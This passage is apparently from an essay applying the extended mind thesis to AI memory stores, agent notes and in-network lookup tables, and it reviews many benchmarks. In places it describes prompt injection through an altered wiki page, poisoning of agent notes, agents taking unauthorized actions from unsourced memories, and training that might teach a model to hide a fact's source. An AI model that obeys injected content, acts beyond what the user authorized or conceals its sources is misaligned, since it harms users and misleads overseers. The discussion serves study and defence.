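However, training can change how a model treats part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the marked part of the prompt. They then gave the model new false facts. On simple questions, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Words for falsehood fell to about the same level as for true facts.

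The trained model still gave way under pressure more often than models with the fact in their weights. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, and warn that this might teach it to keep quiet about the source without making it believe the fact more strongly. They present the method as a research tool, not as something for deployed products. But their work suggests a developer could train a model to treat one part of its context window somewhat as Otto treats his notebook, while remaining cautious about the rest.

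With real stores, it would also help to check the agent's actions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures belief by actions as well as answers, recording which tool the model calls before and after it reads a body of text. For the museum, this would mean checking the address the agent sends to the taxi company as well as the one it gives the user.

The other check is how the model responds to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a belief from its weight, which is how much new evidence is needed to change the belief. A list of 64 observations and a summary of their counts should carry equal weight, but the language models in the study treated them differently. When the model first wrote out the counts during its reasoning, the observations had a weight between 58 and 67 in either form, which is about right.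 Its answer then followed the written count even when the count was wrong. Two agents that both answer "53rd Street" could therefore differ greatly in how easily a stray web page would change each one's answer. If an agent trusts its store as much as what it learned in training, contrary evidence should make it give up a retrieved address about as often as a remembered one.

### Planted sentences and real pages

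The headline figures in the Jeripity Venkata study all come from tests in which a short, assertive false sentence stood alone in the user's message, not from a retrieval system. A real search returns longer pages that may be badly written, out of date or only partly relevant, and the model has to find the useful sentence before it can accept or reject it. The study lists this difference among its limitations.

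Augenstein's group compared artificial tests with real retrieved passages that they collected for checking factual claims. The real passages rarely conflicted with the model's training, and the artificial tests exaggerated how often models reject what they read. Models relied more on passages that closely resembled the question and on direct, assertive text from fact-checking sites, and they were less faithful to long passages.

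The rarity of conflict supports the case for endorsement, because retrieved text usually agrees with a model's weights or adds to them, and the model has less reason to doubt such text. But the other findings suggest that real pages may go unused for reasons unrelated to doubt. If an agent overlooks the museum's address because it is on the ninth page of a guidebook, the agent has neither endorsed nor rejected the address.

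### Developers' rules for retrieved text

Developers are also training models to be more careful with what they retrieve. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that each instruction has an authority level, so that a model can settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Text returned by a tool ranks near the bottom. The original rule, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was that tool outputs are "assumed to contain untrusted data" and that a model must treat any instructions in them as information.

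In one example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell staff to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should point out that this looks wrong and ask before acting. In another example, a web page about tax credits recommends a verification service that would require sending the user's Social Security number in a web address, and the assistant should keep looking for a more legitimate source. More generally, the assistant should assess whether both the tool and the site or party at the other end are trustworthy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

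Documents like these can affect what models do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

Rules of this kind discourage automatic endorsement by directing a model to treat a web page much as Clark says people treat Google results. Oddly, the better a developer teaches a model to judge its sources, the weaker the case that those sources are part of its memory. Clark would probably accept this, since his criterion depends on the thinker's attitude to the resource, not on whether that attitude is wise.

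But the rules are mostly about instructions, and an address isn't an instruction. A model can refuse to follow a web page's instruction to disable two-factor authentication and still accept the museum opening hours listed on the same page. The rules also don't require equal suspicion of every source. A model might reasonably trust a company's own database, or notes it wrote itself, more than a stranger's website, but that difference falls under the origin condition.

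The experiments also provide little evidence of how well such training works on facts. Jeripity Venkata put the planted sentences in the user's message, while Slocum and colleagues, and Sutradhar and Roger, put theirs in the system prompt. OpenAI's rules give both places more authority than tool output. The same false sentence might be less persuasive in a search result, and the obvious next experiment is to move it there and change nothing else.

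### The adoption rate

The adoption rate puts a number on the endorsement condition, as the consultation rate does for constancy. It is the share of relevant retrieved items that the system acts on as true without further checking:

adoption rate = (relevant retrieved items acted on without checking) / (relevant items retrieved)

Suppose an agent retrieves 40 relevant notes over a month. It acts on 30 of them at once, checks six elsewhere before acting, and ignores four. Its adoption rate is 75%, the share it acted on at once. Other occasions when it didn't open the store would lower its consultation rate but not its adoption rate.

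Du and colleagues use a related measure, the context-following rate, which is the number of answers that match the text divided by the number that match either the text or the trained answer. This is suitable for comparing the two sources, but it can hide hesitation because it leaves out all other responses. In Jeripity Venkata's study, after DeepSeek had given its own answer, it followed the text in 53.4% of cases and matched neither source in 25.5%. Its context-following rate is therefore 53.4 / 74.5, or about 72%, but its adoption rate is only 53.4% if hedging and refusing count as failures to adopt the text.

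By Clark's standard, both numbers should be compared with how often the system acts on information from its own weights without checking. An adoption rate of 90% would be a little low for an agent that acts on what it remembers 99% of the time. But 60% might be enough for an agent that checks most of what it remembers, as a developer might reasonably train a medical or legal agent to do.

In direct conflicts under neutral conditions, the models in Jeripity Venkata's study easily met this benchmark. They followed the text more often than their weights, even after giving their own answers. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini reversed this preference almost completely. An adoption rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and reports of one should include how the prompt described the text and where in the context window it appeared. The rate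 is also best read as an upper limit on endorsement, as long as the model may simply be obeying the prompt. Digital Andy, whose prompt told the model to use the retrieved paragraphs, would probably score very high for that reason alone.

Facts about a particular user need a different test. The model's weights contain no information about where most people work or what they eat, so a planted falsehood about them doesn't conflict with anything the model learned in training. The nearest evidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger's false facts about events after the model's training ended. Even their specially trained models tended to attribute these to the prompt, because they had no earlier knowledge of the events. An assistant will therefore probably use a remembered preference readily and say, if asked, that it comes from its saved memories. A tester could check whether the assistant trusts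 that preference as Otto trusts his notebook by having the user mention something that casts doubt on it, such as ordering a steak after the store has recorded that they are vegetarian, and seeing whether the assistant keeps the entry, drops it or asks about it.

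## Checking who endorsed the stored information

Otto can trust his notebook partly because he knows he accepted each piece of information before writing it down. Past endorsement, the fourth condition on Clark and Chalmers's 1998 list, is about an entry's history, while the other three are mainly about how Otto uses it now. An AI system can consult a store constantly, find entries easily and act on them at once without having helped put them there.

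### The argument over the fourth condition

Clark and Chalmers used subliminal perception and memory tampering to question whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, and ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Someone who grows up in a city may believe that one district is expensive without ever having considered the matter. If Inga can hold beliefs that she never consciously accepted, it seems unfair to require that Otto consciously accepted every entry in his notebook. The 2020 paper *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* calls this double standard arbitrary at the least.

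In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers note that constancy may depend on history too, since it partly describes what Otto has done so far. One response they offer is to remove history altogether, so that constancy means only that Otto is disposed to consult the notebook, and past endorsement is dropped. The other is to keep a historical element as long as belief depends mainly on features of the present. They don't choose between these, but the rest of their paper gives more weight to the present. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a person's thought is about can depend on distant history. Clark and Chalmers call that influence passive and contrast it with the notebook, which affects where Otto walks today.

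The philosopher Robert Rupert's 2004 criticism of the 1998 list makes the condition awkward both to drop and to keep. Without it, if Otto always consulted and trusted a telephone directory service, he would count as believing every number it could give him before he asked. But keeping it means that the inner thinker still decides what gets into the mind, because conscious acceptance happens inside the head. The extended mind thesis was supposed to remove that privilege. Clark granted both problems in a 2008 book, writing that the condition "looks too strong" but that dropping it "opens the floodgates" to unwanted beliefs.

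Clark's three-item list therefore has to limit the number of beliefs in some other way. It excludes Clark's example of mobile Google only because people are wary of search results. Someone who trusted those results as much as a clear memory would meet all three criteria, and so count as already believing whatever the search engine would return. Few people are that trusting, but the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments often were.

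*Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* rejects the fourth condition but keeps the idea that consciousness matters. It proposes transparent access as the mark of the mental, meaning that we act on our own mental states without asking whether they are really ours. Otto's notebook fits this criterion, since he uses it without thinking about it. The criterion is less helpful for an AI system because it relies on consciousness to define what is mental, and whether these systems are conscious is disputed.

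### A handbook that the system never accepted

Suppose a hospital connects an agent to a 900-page drug handbook. Software searches the handbook on every query and nearly always returns the right page, and the agent acts on what it reads. The handbook meets Clark's three criteria about as well as Otto's notebook does, so by those criteria the agent already believes the dose on a page it has never retrieved. Under the 1998 list, the agent doesn't have that belief, because the handbook's contents were accepted only by whoever at the hospital chose the book, and never by the model or its harness.

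The paragraphs stored in Digital Andy exist because Clark presumably accepted most of the claims in them. The language model that reads them had no part in that acceptance.

A strict requirement of past endorsement rules out too much, because a model never endorsed its training text either. Training adjusted the weights to predict a vast number of sentences written by strangers, some of them false, and the model never decided to believe any of them. If the lack of past endorsement disqualifies the handbook, it also disqualifies the weights, which are the best candidate for a model's own memory.

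The weights still differ from the handbook in a way that seems to matter, because training text went through the network and changed it. A fact that appeared many times left a stronger trace than one that appeared once. Inga's unnoticed beliefs also reached her through her own eyes and ears. This suggests a weaker condition, that information must have entered the store through something the system itself did with it. Agent notes can meet this condition, but an uploaded handbook can't.

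Common-sense functionalism, the theory of mind behind Clark's argument, gives the weaker condition some support. As Wadham explains it, a belief is a state with a certain role, which includes typically being caused by appropriate perceptions. A note that an agent writes after reading the museum's website has roughly that kind of cause. Since beliefs only typically have such causes, an unusual history counts against an entry being a belief but doesn't rule it out.

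On this version, part of a corpus can change its status. If the agent retrieves a dose from a handbook, uses it and copies it into its notes, the copy is there because of something the agent did, but the rest of the handbook is not in the corpus for that reason.

### Five ways an entry gets into an agent's notes

The word "notes" suggests that the agent wrote them, but entries can arrive by at least five routes.

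| How the entry got there | Who accepted it | Similar case for Otto |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it while working | The agent, if it was relying on the information | Otto writes down the address |
| A second model extracted it from a transcript | Unclear, since one model handled the information and another chose to keep it | A companion keeps the notebook by listening to Otto |
| The user dictated it | The user, and perhaps the agent | A friend tells Otto to write something down |
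| The agent copied it from a web page | The page's author, and the agent only if it assessed the page | Otto pastes in a newspaper cutting |
| An earlier model version wrote it | The earlier model | Otto inherits someone else's notebook |

The first route is closest to Otto's if the agent is the model plus its harness, which lasts from one conversation to the next. If the agent is a single conversation, it has accepted only the entries it wrote itself.

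Whether the system includes the harness matters even more for extraction. When OpenAI's Codex summarizes past work in the background, the agent that did the work doesn't decide what to keep. If the harness is part of the system, this resembles a brain storing some of the day's events without the person choosing which, but if the system is the model alone, it is more like someone else writing in a person's notebook.

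Dictation by itself isn't a serious obstacle to endorsement, because people accept a great deal on the word of others, as Inga did when a friend told her about the exhibition. But it matters what the user dictated. An assistant that stores "I'm vegetarian" has good reason to accept it, since the user is the best available authority on that fact. With a claim about the world, such as "The Great Wall is visible from space," the assistant can record that the user believes it without believing it too.

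Inherited notes are a problem peculiar to machines, because a company can replace a system's model and leave its notes in place. Suppose the old model wrote "split long edits into small pieces, because I lose track". This was true of the old model but may be false of the new one, which reads the note in the first person and has no memory of its own to check it against. If the system is defined by its harness, the note still counts as endorsed in the past, much as an adult once endorsed things that only their younger self would defend.

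### What could replace a conscious decision

Clark and Chalmers required that the stored information had been consciously endorsed, and no one can currently show that a language model is conscious. This is less of a difficulty than it looks, because they were unsure that belief requires conscious endorsement. If people can have beliefs they never consciously accepted, then requiring consciousness was too strict, and a version of the condition for AI systems needs only a counterpart to acceptance.

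The simplest substitute for conscious endorsement is the agent's decision to save a note, since the agent has picked one fact out of everything in its context window. But an agent can save a claim without accepting it. It may write "user says the museum has moved; check this", as Otto might note down a rumor. A better sign is that the agent was already acting on the information when it saved it, for example because it had just booked a taxi to the museum's new address. A tester could check whether the agent, at the moment of writing, would use the fact as a premise in some other task.

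A check before writing is more demanding. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called CUPMEM that makes such a check. When a new conversation arrives, the software picks out anything that might change its stored information about the user, then searches for older entries that the change could affect, even indirectly. A language model keeps each of these entries, replaces it, or marks it as out of date or unresolved. Only entries that survive this check can guide later answers. This resembles endorsement in one important way, because the model could have rejected the entry.

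Clark (2015) suggests something similar for people in *What "extended me" knows*. He reconciles the extended mind with the idea that knowing something takes skill on the knower's part by appealing to "sub-personal forms of epistemic hygiene", meaning checks the person doesn't consciously carry out. A filter in an agent's software could be a check of that kind, though Clark also asks how much careful checking we should still expect from the person.

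The timing of a check also affects the endorsement condition from the previous section. If Otto examined every entry each time he read it, he would fail automatic endorsement. If he were careful about what he wrote, he could reasonably read it without scrutiny. The same applies to software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, check memories between retrieval and answering. Their controller scores the retrieved memories on their relevance, their agreement with one another and the risk of the topic, and it can withhold them.

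They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with a store that held both correct answers and misconceptions. The model gave false answers 23.0% of the time without memory, 53.0% with ordinary retrieval and 23.3% with the check. The check removed nearly all the added errors, but on this measure the system did no better than with no store. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, so a system that needs such a filter each time it reads its notes isn't using them as he does.

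### How condensed notes lose their source

Software usually condenses a conversation before storing it, and this can erase the record of who accepted what. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of the note "The user lives in Seattle". The same note could come from the user's own statement or from a third party's, but only the first would justify changing the user's profile.

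The test used 350 pairs of conversations, built from 50 records of agents handling airline, retail and telecom customers. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes only from a source such as an outside report, a tool or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. Seven models then condensed the conversations under seven sets of note-writing instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems.

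In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The exception, GPT-5.5 with instructions from Mem0, recorded none of the claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had never adopted, kept 8.2% with the source intact and overstated the standing of 17.8%, so about two thirds of the claims they kept were overstated. When Zhan and colleagues told the models which passage to keep, the share of overstated claims rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

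They next gave the notes to agents that had a tool for acting on them. When a note stated a claim without its source, the agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had never authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had. The agents evidently couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart, and nothing in the note distinguished them. Naming the source in the note's wording lowered the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what each claim could be used for lowered it to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the wording also named the source.

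A final test covered the whole process from conversation to action, with a model assigning the labels automatically. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before (40.0%, against 39.7%). The labels follow a fixed policy that treats everything a tool returns as unendorsed, so an accurate calendar gets the same label as a stranger's email. Another designer might choose a different policy.

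The fourth condition concerns the system's endorsement rather than the user's, but these experiments still bear on it. Otto wrote every entry in his notebook, so he can trust all of it without asking who wrote each one. A store that mixes the five kinds of entry doesn't justify that trust unless each entry is labeled with its origin or the software admits only entries that the system has accepted. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by getting a false claim into an agent's notes.

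Losing the source also makes conflicting records harder to handle. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases in which a user's records conflict and nothing available settles the matter. In one, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim, and the store contains both a written policy and an unconfirmed verbal exception. Yang and colleagues compared models that received a complete set of memories with models that relied on a memory system to extract them from dialogues. The memory systems often kept the facts but dropped the context, time and source needed to interpret them. Otto would have the same trouble if his notebook contained two contradictory instructions and no record of who gave him either.

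### When the store records what the user believes

A note can accurately record someone's belief and still mislead an agent that treats the record as evidence that the belief is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure memory-induced sycophancy and tests for it with entries such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. In a preliminary test, adding a wrong but familiar-sounding memory before a factual question lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of its answers that followed the mistaken belief from 24.3% to 52.3%.

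The full test used two models with seven memory systems, and on factual questions both models were less accurate with every system than with no memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with it. For three of the systems, Xiang and colleagues examined the errors that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made across the benchmark. It had received the relevant memories in 61% to 62% of them, so most of these errors arose after retrieval.

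Such an agent does rather well on Clark's test of automatic endorsement, since it adopts what it finds. Under the fourth condition, the problem is that the entry is there because the user accepted the claim, yet the agent behaves as if it had accepted the claim itself. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace agents' decisions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influences an action from what supports it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

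When DeepSeek had the full conversation, an instruction to use memory only where appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on requests for personal recommendations, where the model was supposed to use the memory.

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points, depending on how the model got its memories. The largest drops came on personal recommendations, where the memories were valid and relying on them was correct. This doesn't fit Xiang and colleagues' explanation that the question makes the model rely more on misleading memories. The simpler explanation is that the model abandoned good answers when questioned. An agent that drops an entry whenever someone questions it hasn't accepted it as Otto accepts what is in his notebook, even if it otherwise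 acts on the entry.

### Entries that were once true

The 1998 condition requires only that Otto accepted an entry in the past. It doesn't cover what happens when he later learns something that ought to change his mind. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she normally updates her belief without searching for the old one, but Otto's old page stays the same until he finds it and crosses it out. A useful version of the condition should therefore also cover withdrawing acceptance when the evidence changes.

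Chao and colleagues tested whether AI systems stop relying on a stored fact when it goes out of date and nobody announces the change. In their example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but a sensible assistant would stop suggesting the bike. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, set within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. The first is whether the user still cycles to work. The second takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the daily ride. The third just asks for a commute plan.

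Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested in early 2026, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Current models may do much better. In scenarios where the old and new remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly. When the user's request assumed that the old fact was still true, Gemini rejected the assumption only 30% of the time.

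One memory system, LightMem, recalled the relevant old entry alongside new evidence in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store with the new entries, and nothing showed which should replace the other. CUPMEM, which decides which entry is current when it writes to the store, scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. Chao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and CUPMEM, which may have helped CUPMEM's score. When simply asked for a plan, CUPMEM still failed more often than Gemini did.

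*PACMI* (2026), a method for retiring invalid memories, tracks which entries depend on which, so that a change in one can prompt a review of related entries, such as restaurant suggestions. It also keeps retired entries as a record of the past, much as Otto could cross out the museum's old address without tearing out the page and still say where the museum used to be.

### Which old notes a model believes

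Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, looked more closely at what makes a model follow an outdated note. They tested four versions of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 short scenarios in which the model had to choose an action, such as booking a room. Because the models are small, the results are better evidence of how trust can work than of how today's leading systems behave.

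In half of the scenarios, the model couldn't complete the task without the stored fact, and the stored fact was out of date. The models acted on it between 92% and 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran describe this as excessive trust, which seems harsh, because the prompt contained nothing to show that the entry was old and Otto would have done the same. The result is better evidence that the models use stored facts as Otto does when they have nothing else to rely on.

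The other half also gave the model the correct value in an up-to-date entry, as if from a calendar. The three larger models then never followed a plain outdated note, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. The results changed when Hu and Ramachandran made the note look more current. In the most misleading version, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it in every case and the smallest in 63%.

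The date was the main reason. Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four features of the note. Dating the wrong note later than the correct entry made the largest model follow it 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the smallest, and a one-day difference was enough. The larger models also read dates more accurately, and were apparently applying a sensible rule, to prefer the newer entry, to a false date. Claiming that the note came from an official source made much less difference, between 11 and 14 points.

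Removing the heading that identified the text as notes raised the models' reliance on it by 23 to 39 points at every size. Otto, by contrast, has a reason to trust an entry when he knows it comes from his notebook.

Marking each item with its source and date raised the two larger models' accuracy from about 40% to at least 90%, but left the smaller two below 80%. Removing the outdated entry before the model saw it brought all four to 95% or more. Checking information when it is written to the store is again more reliable, at least for weak models.

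### Does a model trust its own writing more?

If models favored text they had written, agent notes would have something like the standing that Otto's handwriting gives his entries. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two conflicting passages, one generated by a language model and one retrieved, with the correct answer in only one of them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to follow the generated passage, even when it was wrong. But Tan and colleagues traced this partly to the generated passages matching the question more closely and partly to the retrieved ones being incomplete extracts, and neither cause involves a model recognizing its own writing.

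Later results also suggest that authorship has little effect by itself. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude and GPT-5.5 usually gave up their own answers when a planted sentence contradicted them. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document and an earlier message. The smallest model followed the memory 31% of the time, the document 62% and the earlier message 22%. The largest model followed each less than 4% of the time, with no significant difference between the memory and the document.

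None of these experiments isolates the effect of authorship. A direct test would give a model two notes with identical wording and format, one that it wrote during earlier work and one that another model wrote, and measure how much contrary evidence it takes for the model to reject each one. If both took the same amount, past endorsement would describe how a note arose but make no difference to how the system uses it.

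## Retrieval through the prompt and retrieval inside the network

Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga recalls the address without reading anything. Most AI memory resembles the notebook in this respect, because it reaches the network as text in the prompt. Engineers have also built stores that bypass the prompt and either feed information to the network partway through its computation or adjust its prediction at the end. One team named its version after Clark and Chalmers's paper. If being close to the thinker makes something part of a mind, these stores should be the strongest candidates.

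During a forward pass, the network converts each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text so far is "The Museum of Modern Art is on", software could add a note about 53rd Street to the prompt before the first layer, supply stored vectors for the layers to use, or raise the probability of "53rd" after the last layer.

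### Correcting the output probabilities

Changing the final probabilities is the simplest of these to follow. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a store by running a finished language model once over a collection of text. At each position they saved the vector that the model had computed for the text so far, together with the word that actually came next. When the model later has to continue a new sentence, software finds the 1,024 saved vectors closest to the model's current one. It turns the words attached to them into probabilities, with closer neighbors counting for more, and mixes these with the model's own:

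p = λ · p(store) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the store's share. Suppose λ is 0.25, the store gives "53rd", the correct street, a probability of 0.8, and the model alone gives it 0.1. The mixture gives "53rd" 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, nearly triple the model's own probability. But if the model gives "51st" 0.6 and the store gives it 0.1, the mixture gives "51st" 0.475, and the system will usually answer wrongly. Raising λ to 0.65 reverses the order, with 0.555 for "53rd" and 0.275 for "51st".

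Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted sample text. The best value was 0.25 for a model predicting the kind of Wikipedia text it had trained on, and 0.65 for a model trained on Wikipedia that predicted books using a store made from books. How much the system relies on its store is therefore set by one number, which a developer picks in advance and which applies to every entry. The model can't reject an entry either. If all the neighbors have the same next word, that word gets a probability of at least λ, however unlikely the model by itself would make it.

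At least for the small models of 2019, having text in the store improved predictions more than training on it did. Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of 3 billion, reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion, without a store, reached 15.17.

This design also avoids one complaint about Digital Andy, whose search responded only to the user's words. Here the search query is the model's own internal state, which changes with every word, much as Inga's recall follows her train of thought.

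### Stored vectors and the Extended Mind Transformer

A language model already retrieves information from its own prompt through attention. Each token has a key, which later tokens can match against, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. To process a new token, a layer compares that token's query with the keys and adds up the values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A designer can add a store by letting a layer compare its queries with keys from outside the prompt.

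RETRO, the system that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, does this with retrieved text. It cuts its input into chunks of 64 tokens, and a separate program searches a database for passages similar to each chunk. A small second network converts these passages into vectors, and every third layer of the main model, starting with the sixth, attends to them. With a database of 2 trillion tokens and 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, RETRO performed about as well on a broad collection of texts. RETRO is fairly close to prompt retrieval because a network still has to process the passages each time, but the passages never join the text that the model is continuing.

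Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, removed the second reading. As their model works through a long document, it saves the keys and values it has already computed, and one layer searches them for the 32 closest matches. The layer then combines what it finds there with what it finds in the nearby text:

result = g · (from memory) + (1 − g) · (from nearby text)

This has the same form as the nearest-neighbor formula, but training, rather than a developer, sets g. Each attention head (one of several lookups that a layer runs in parallel) has its own g, which does not change with the text. During training, most heads came to rely almost entirely on the memory. Otto relies on his notebook about as heavily, but he keeps it, whereas this system empties its memory at the start of each new document. At best the memory is extended working memory, since nothing in it lasts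 long enough to be a standing belief.

Klett and Ahle's *Supersizing Transformers* (2023) describes "extended mind transformers", which need no extra training. Software runs a document through an existing model once and saves the internal states. Every layer can then attend to the closest matches among those states for each token the model generates. Klett and Ahle argue that this closely mimics Otto's relationship with his notebook, since the information is "constantly and immediately accessible, automatically endorsed, and reliably referenced".

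Klett and Ahle (2024) later gave evidence for the first part in *Extended Mind Transformers*. A model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered between 34% and 39% of questions about stored documents when all its layers could reach the store. When only the last half or the last third of the layers could, it got at most nine right in any group of 164 to 224 questions. They take this as support for Clark and Chalmers's requirement of constant access, but it is better evidence about where in a network information has to arrive to be useful. For Otto, constant access concerns the occasions on which he consults his notebook, such as before setting off. A store connected to every layer meets that condition by design, as always-on retrieval does.

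The evidence for automatic endorsement is weaker. Klett and Ahle asked questions about Wikipedia articles in which they had replaced the correct answers with false ones, for example crediting "These Boots Were Made for Walking" to Terry Allen instead of Lee Hazlewood. With the article in the store inside the network, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the altered answer 39% of the time for articles of about 2,000 tokens and 34% for those of about 16,000. With the article in the prompt, a model of the same size gave it 43% and 18% of the time. Storing the article inside the network helped with documents much longer than those the model had trained on, but slightly hurt with short ones. Both models usually failed to give the altered answer, although in some of these cases they may never have found the name.

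Klett and Ahle also asked a model when the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck became a French citizen, and stored a paragraph that gives the answer, 1971. Without the store, the model answered the late 1950s. It answered the early 1960s when each token could draw on five stored matches, the early 1970s with six, and 1971 with eight. They see the shifting answer as a useful sign that the model was unsure. But nobody who read the paragraph would answer "early 1960s", so the store can evidently influence an answer without supplying it. Otto's notebook, by contrast, gives him the address written in it, even if he half remembers a different one.

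### Lookup tables in released models

In 2024, Klett and Ahle could still write that nobody used retrieval inside the network in practice. That changed in 2026 with Engram, a lookup table that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At each token, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the system fetches those rows. Each row is a vector that training has shaped. The network then computes a gate, which sets how much the fetched rows count:

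gate = σ(h · k / √d)

contribution = gate × v

Here h is the network's current internal state, d is its length, and k and v are two vectors computed from the rows. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the rows fit the context badly, the gate moves toward zero, so they have almost no effect.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with such a table and then switched the table off. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The table evidently held many of the model's facts. Some of the loss may have come from disrupting the network, since it had never trained without the table.

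DeepSeek, the company where most of this team works, has since put the design into a released model. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 196 billion parameters in the tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) blanked the tables and found that accuracy on PopQA, the set of factual questions that Jeripity Venkata used, fell 36.8 points, from about 52% to about 16%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. The recent model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table.

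Chen and colleagues also recorded the gate's value while the DeepSeek model processed the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The value was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". By a measure based on the square of the gate, the same row for "a good" counted 57 times as much in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

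These rows are weights, because training set them along with the rest of the network, but they also resemble a store, since a computer can keep them outside the graphics processor that runs the network and fetch them as needed. Cheng and colleagues found that this slowed generation by less than 3%, even for a table of 100 billion parameters. By the parity principle, it makes no difference which chip holds the rows. Ordinary weights may work in much the same way. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the feed-forward layers of a standard language model as sets of keys and values, with each input matched against the keys. If so, an Engram table only separates out a kind of lookup that networks already perform.

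Because of this separation, people can change individual entries. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, uses the example of Maya, whose assistant has learned over many months that her cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez. Li stores this fact in about 16 rows of the table, which the model never reads as text, instead of adding it to the prompt. The system looks up these rows only when the words that trigger the fact appear. In Li's small models, the edit left the processing of unrelated text unchanged, and many users' facts could share one table. With more than about 100 stored facts, the method beat a prompt-retrieval system built on a model 2.5 times larger.

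### What depth does to each condition

| Design | What the store holds | What sets an entry's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt retrieval | Text | The network's processing of the whole prompt, including any instructions about the text |
| Nearest-neighbor model | Vectors for past contexts, each with the word that came next | λ, one number for all entries |
| Memorizing Transformers | Keys and values from earlier in the document | The match with the query, then a trained number for each head |
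| Extended Mind Transformers | Keys and values from a chosen document | The match with the query and a developer's limit on the number of matches |
| Engram | Trained rows for short sequences of tokens | A gate that compares the rows with the network's current state |

These designs meet the constancy condition almost automatically. RETRO searches once for every 64 tokens, and the rest look something up at every token they process. Their consultation rates are close to 100%, but as with always-on retrieval, a high rate is weak evidence that the system relies on the store. Unlike Otto, who acts on what he reads in his notebook, Engram can fetch a row and then give it almost no weight.

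Access is also quick, but constant access to a store doesn't guarantee access to a particular entry. An Engram table finds rows by wording alone, so the model may miss a fact when a user phrases the question differently. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrote facts in a model's table and tested the model on reworded questions. About 2% of these questions triggered none of the rows changed for the fact, and they accounted for half of the failures. These misses are accessibility failures, like the one in the Amara case.

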